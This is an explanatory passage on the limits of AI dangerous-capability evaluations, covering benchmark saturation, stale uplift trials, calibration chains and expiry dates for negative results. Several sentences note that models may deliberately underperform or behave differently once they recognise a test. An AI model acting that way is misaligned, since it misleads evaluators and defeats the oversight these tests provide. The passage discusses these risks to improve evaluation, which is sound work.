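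### What can a saturated test still show?

A test is saturated when nearly every system passes it. SecureBio says benchmarks typically last a few generations of models before this happens.

Improvement is hard to detect once a test is saturated. In NIST's hierarchical model, if all questions are equally difficult, a one-unit gain in ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. With 200 questions, the first rise is nearly five times its standard error, while the second is only 1.7 times and could easily be chance.

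A pass on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that a new system is dangerous, but a small model's failure can still help rule out danger. If a leading model fails a test that its predecessors passed, evaluators should look for a fault in the set-up, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. They can also record how much time and money each system needs to pass, since both may keep falling after the scores stop rising.

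*Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, argues that as models reach the top of capability benchmarks, whether they would use a dangerous ability matters as much as whether they have it. This shifts attention to tests of behaviour, which are more vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested.

### Results that are out of date on publication

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 but published it in 2026, so its results were already dated. The review by Uuk and colleagues is also dated. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as already a generation behind the best.

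Positive results stay relevant for longer than negative ones. A reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives dangerous uplift, its successor presumably does too, and the question becomes whether the safeguards work. A negative result says much less about a more capable successor. Its useful life, counted from the tested model's release, is roughly

months = (dangerous uplift − upper limit for the tested model) ÷ fastest plausible rise per month

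Suppose a doubling of success is dangerous, a trial puts the uplift below 1.4, and uplift could rise by 0.1 a month. Uplift could then reach the dangerous level six months after the trial starts. If the trial takes three months and analysis and publication take another five, the result will be published two months after that point.

Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate had an upper limit of 2.62, so it couldn't rule out a doubling even for the models they tested.

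### Ways to keep a calibration current

SecureBio's plan to use a few trials to interpret cheap tests depends on a stable relation between test scores and uplift. Repeating the same trial with each year's models would show whether that relation has changed. But people without a model may also perform differently from one year to the next, for example because ordinary search tools now include AI. A repeat would therefore need one group with only the internet, one with the old model and one with the new model. Hong and colleagues would have needed 250 people per group to detect a doubling, so three groups would require 750 people, about five times as many as in their trial.

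An easier option is to give several models both the old test and its replacement, so that evaluators can convert scores from one to the other. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on the old test and 20, 30 and 40 on the new one, adding 40 to a new score gives the old equivalent, at least within that range. But errors accumulate over a chain of such conversions. If each is typically off by 2 points at random, nine in a row will typically be off by about 6. If all nine are off by 2 points in the same direction, the total error is 18. The chain also preserves only the scale of the scores, so evaluators can't use it to tell whether a given score still means the same danger.

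Evaluators could instead state which model version, tools, budget and users a result covers. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose restricting each claim according to how behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use. For example, a claim that a model can do something under the tested conditions remains true even if it behaves differently elsewhere, but a claim that it does so in less than 10% of uses may be false. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* similarly recommends version numbers for models, graders and procedures so that people can compare results over time.

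An expiry date would stop people from relying on an old negative result just because nobody had replaced it. The result should also expire early after specified events, such as the model getting a new tool, receiving further training, or scoring outside the range used for calibration.

| Remedy | Main benefit | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Measure the relation between scores and uplift again | New models arrive faster than results |
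| Overlapping tests | Keep scores comparable after saturation | The tests share an error, or errors accumulate |
| Range of validity | Shows which uses the evidence covers | The decision concerns something outside the range |
| Expiry date | Removes old reassurance | Ability jumps before the date |

### Can recalibration keep up?

The best case for these remedies comes from Lucas's own distinction. Evaluators who recalibrate often and judge only the next model don't need a relation that holds for decades, so they are like the short-term forecasters whose success he accepted. Estrella and Fuhrer's results also suggest that a relation can be more stable than theory predicts. SecureBio argues that people who dismiss evaluations are asking for better evidence than the cost of trials and the pace of releases allow.

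Lucas warned, however, that some policies, such as a temporary tax increase, change behaviour at once. Estrella and Fuhrer cautioned that an economic model that was stable through past changes may not remain stable through future ones. Recalibration also can't correct for a system that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, unless the new data come from conditions it doesn't recognise as tests. It also can't account in advance for a route to harm that first appears in the next model.

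Recalibration can probably handle gradual changes, such as leaked questions or a slow rise in ability, if it happens faster than the changes. In the example with a useful life of six months, results took eight months to appear. A developer in that position would never have a current negative result, however many trials it ran. It would have to get results sooner, require a lower upper limit from each trial, slow its releases or keep the safeguards on.
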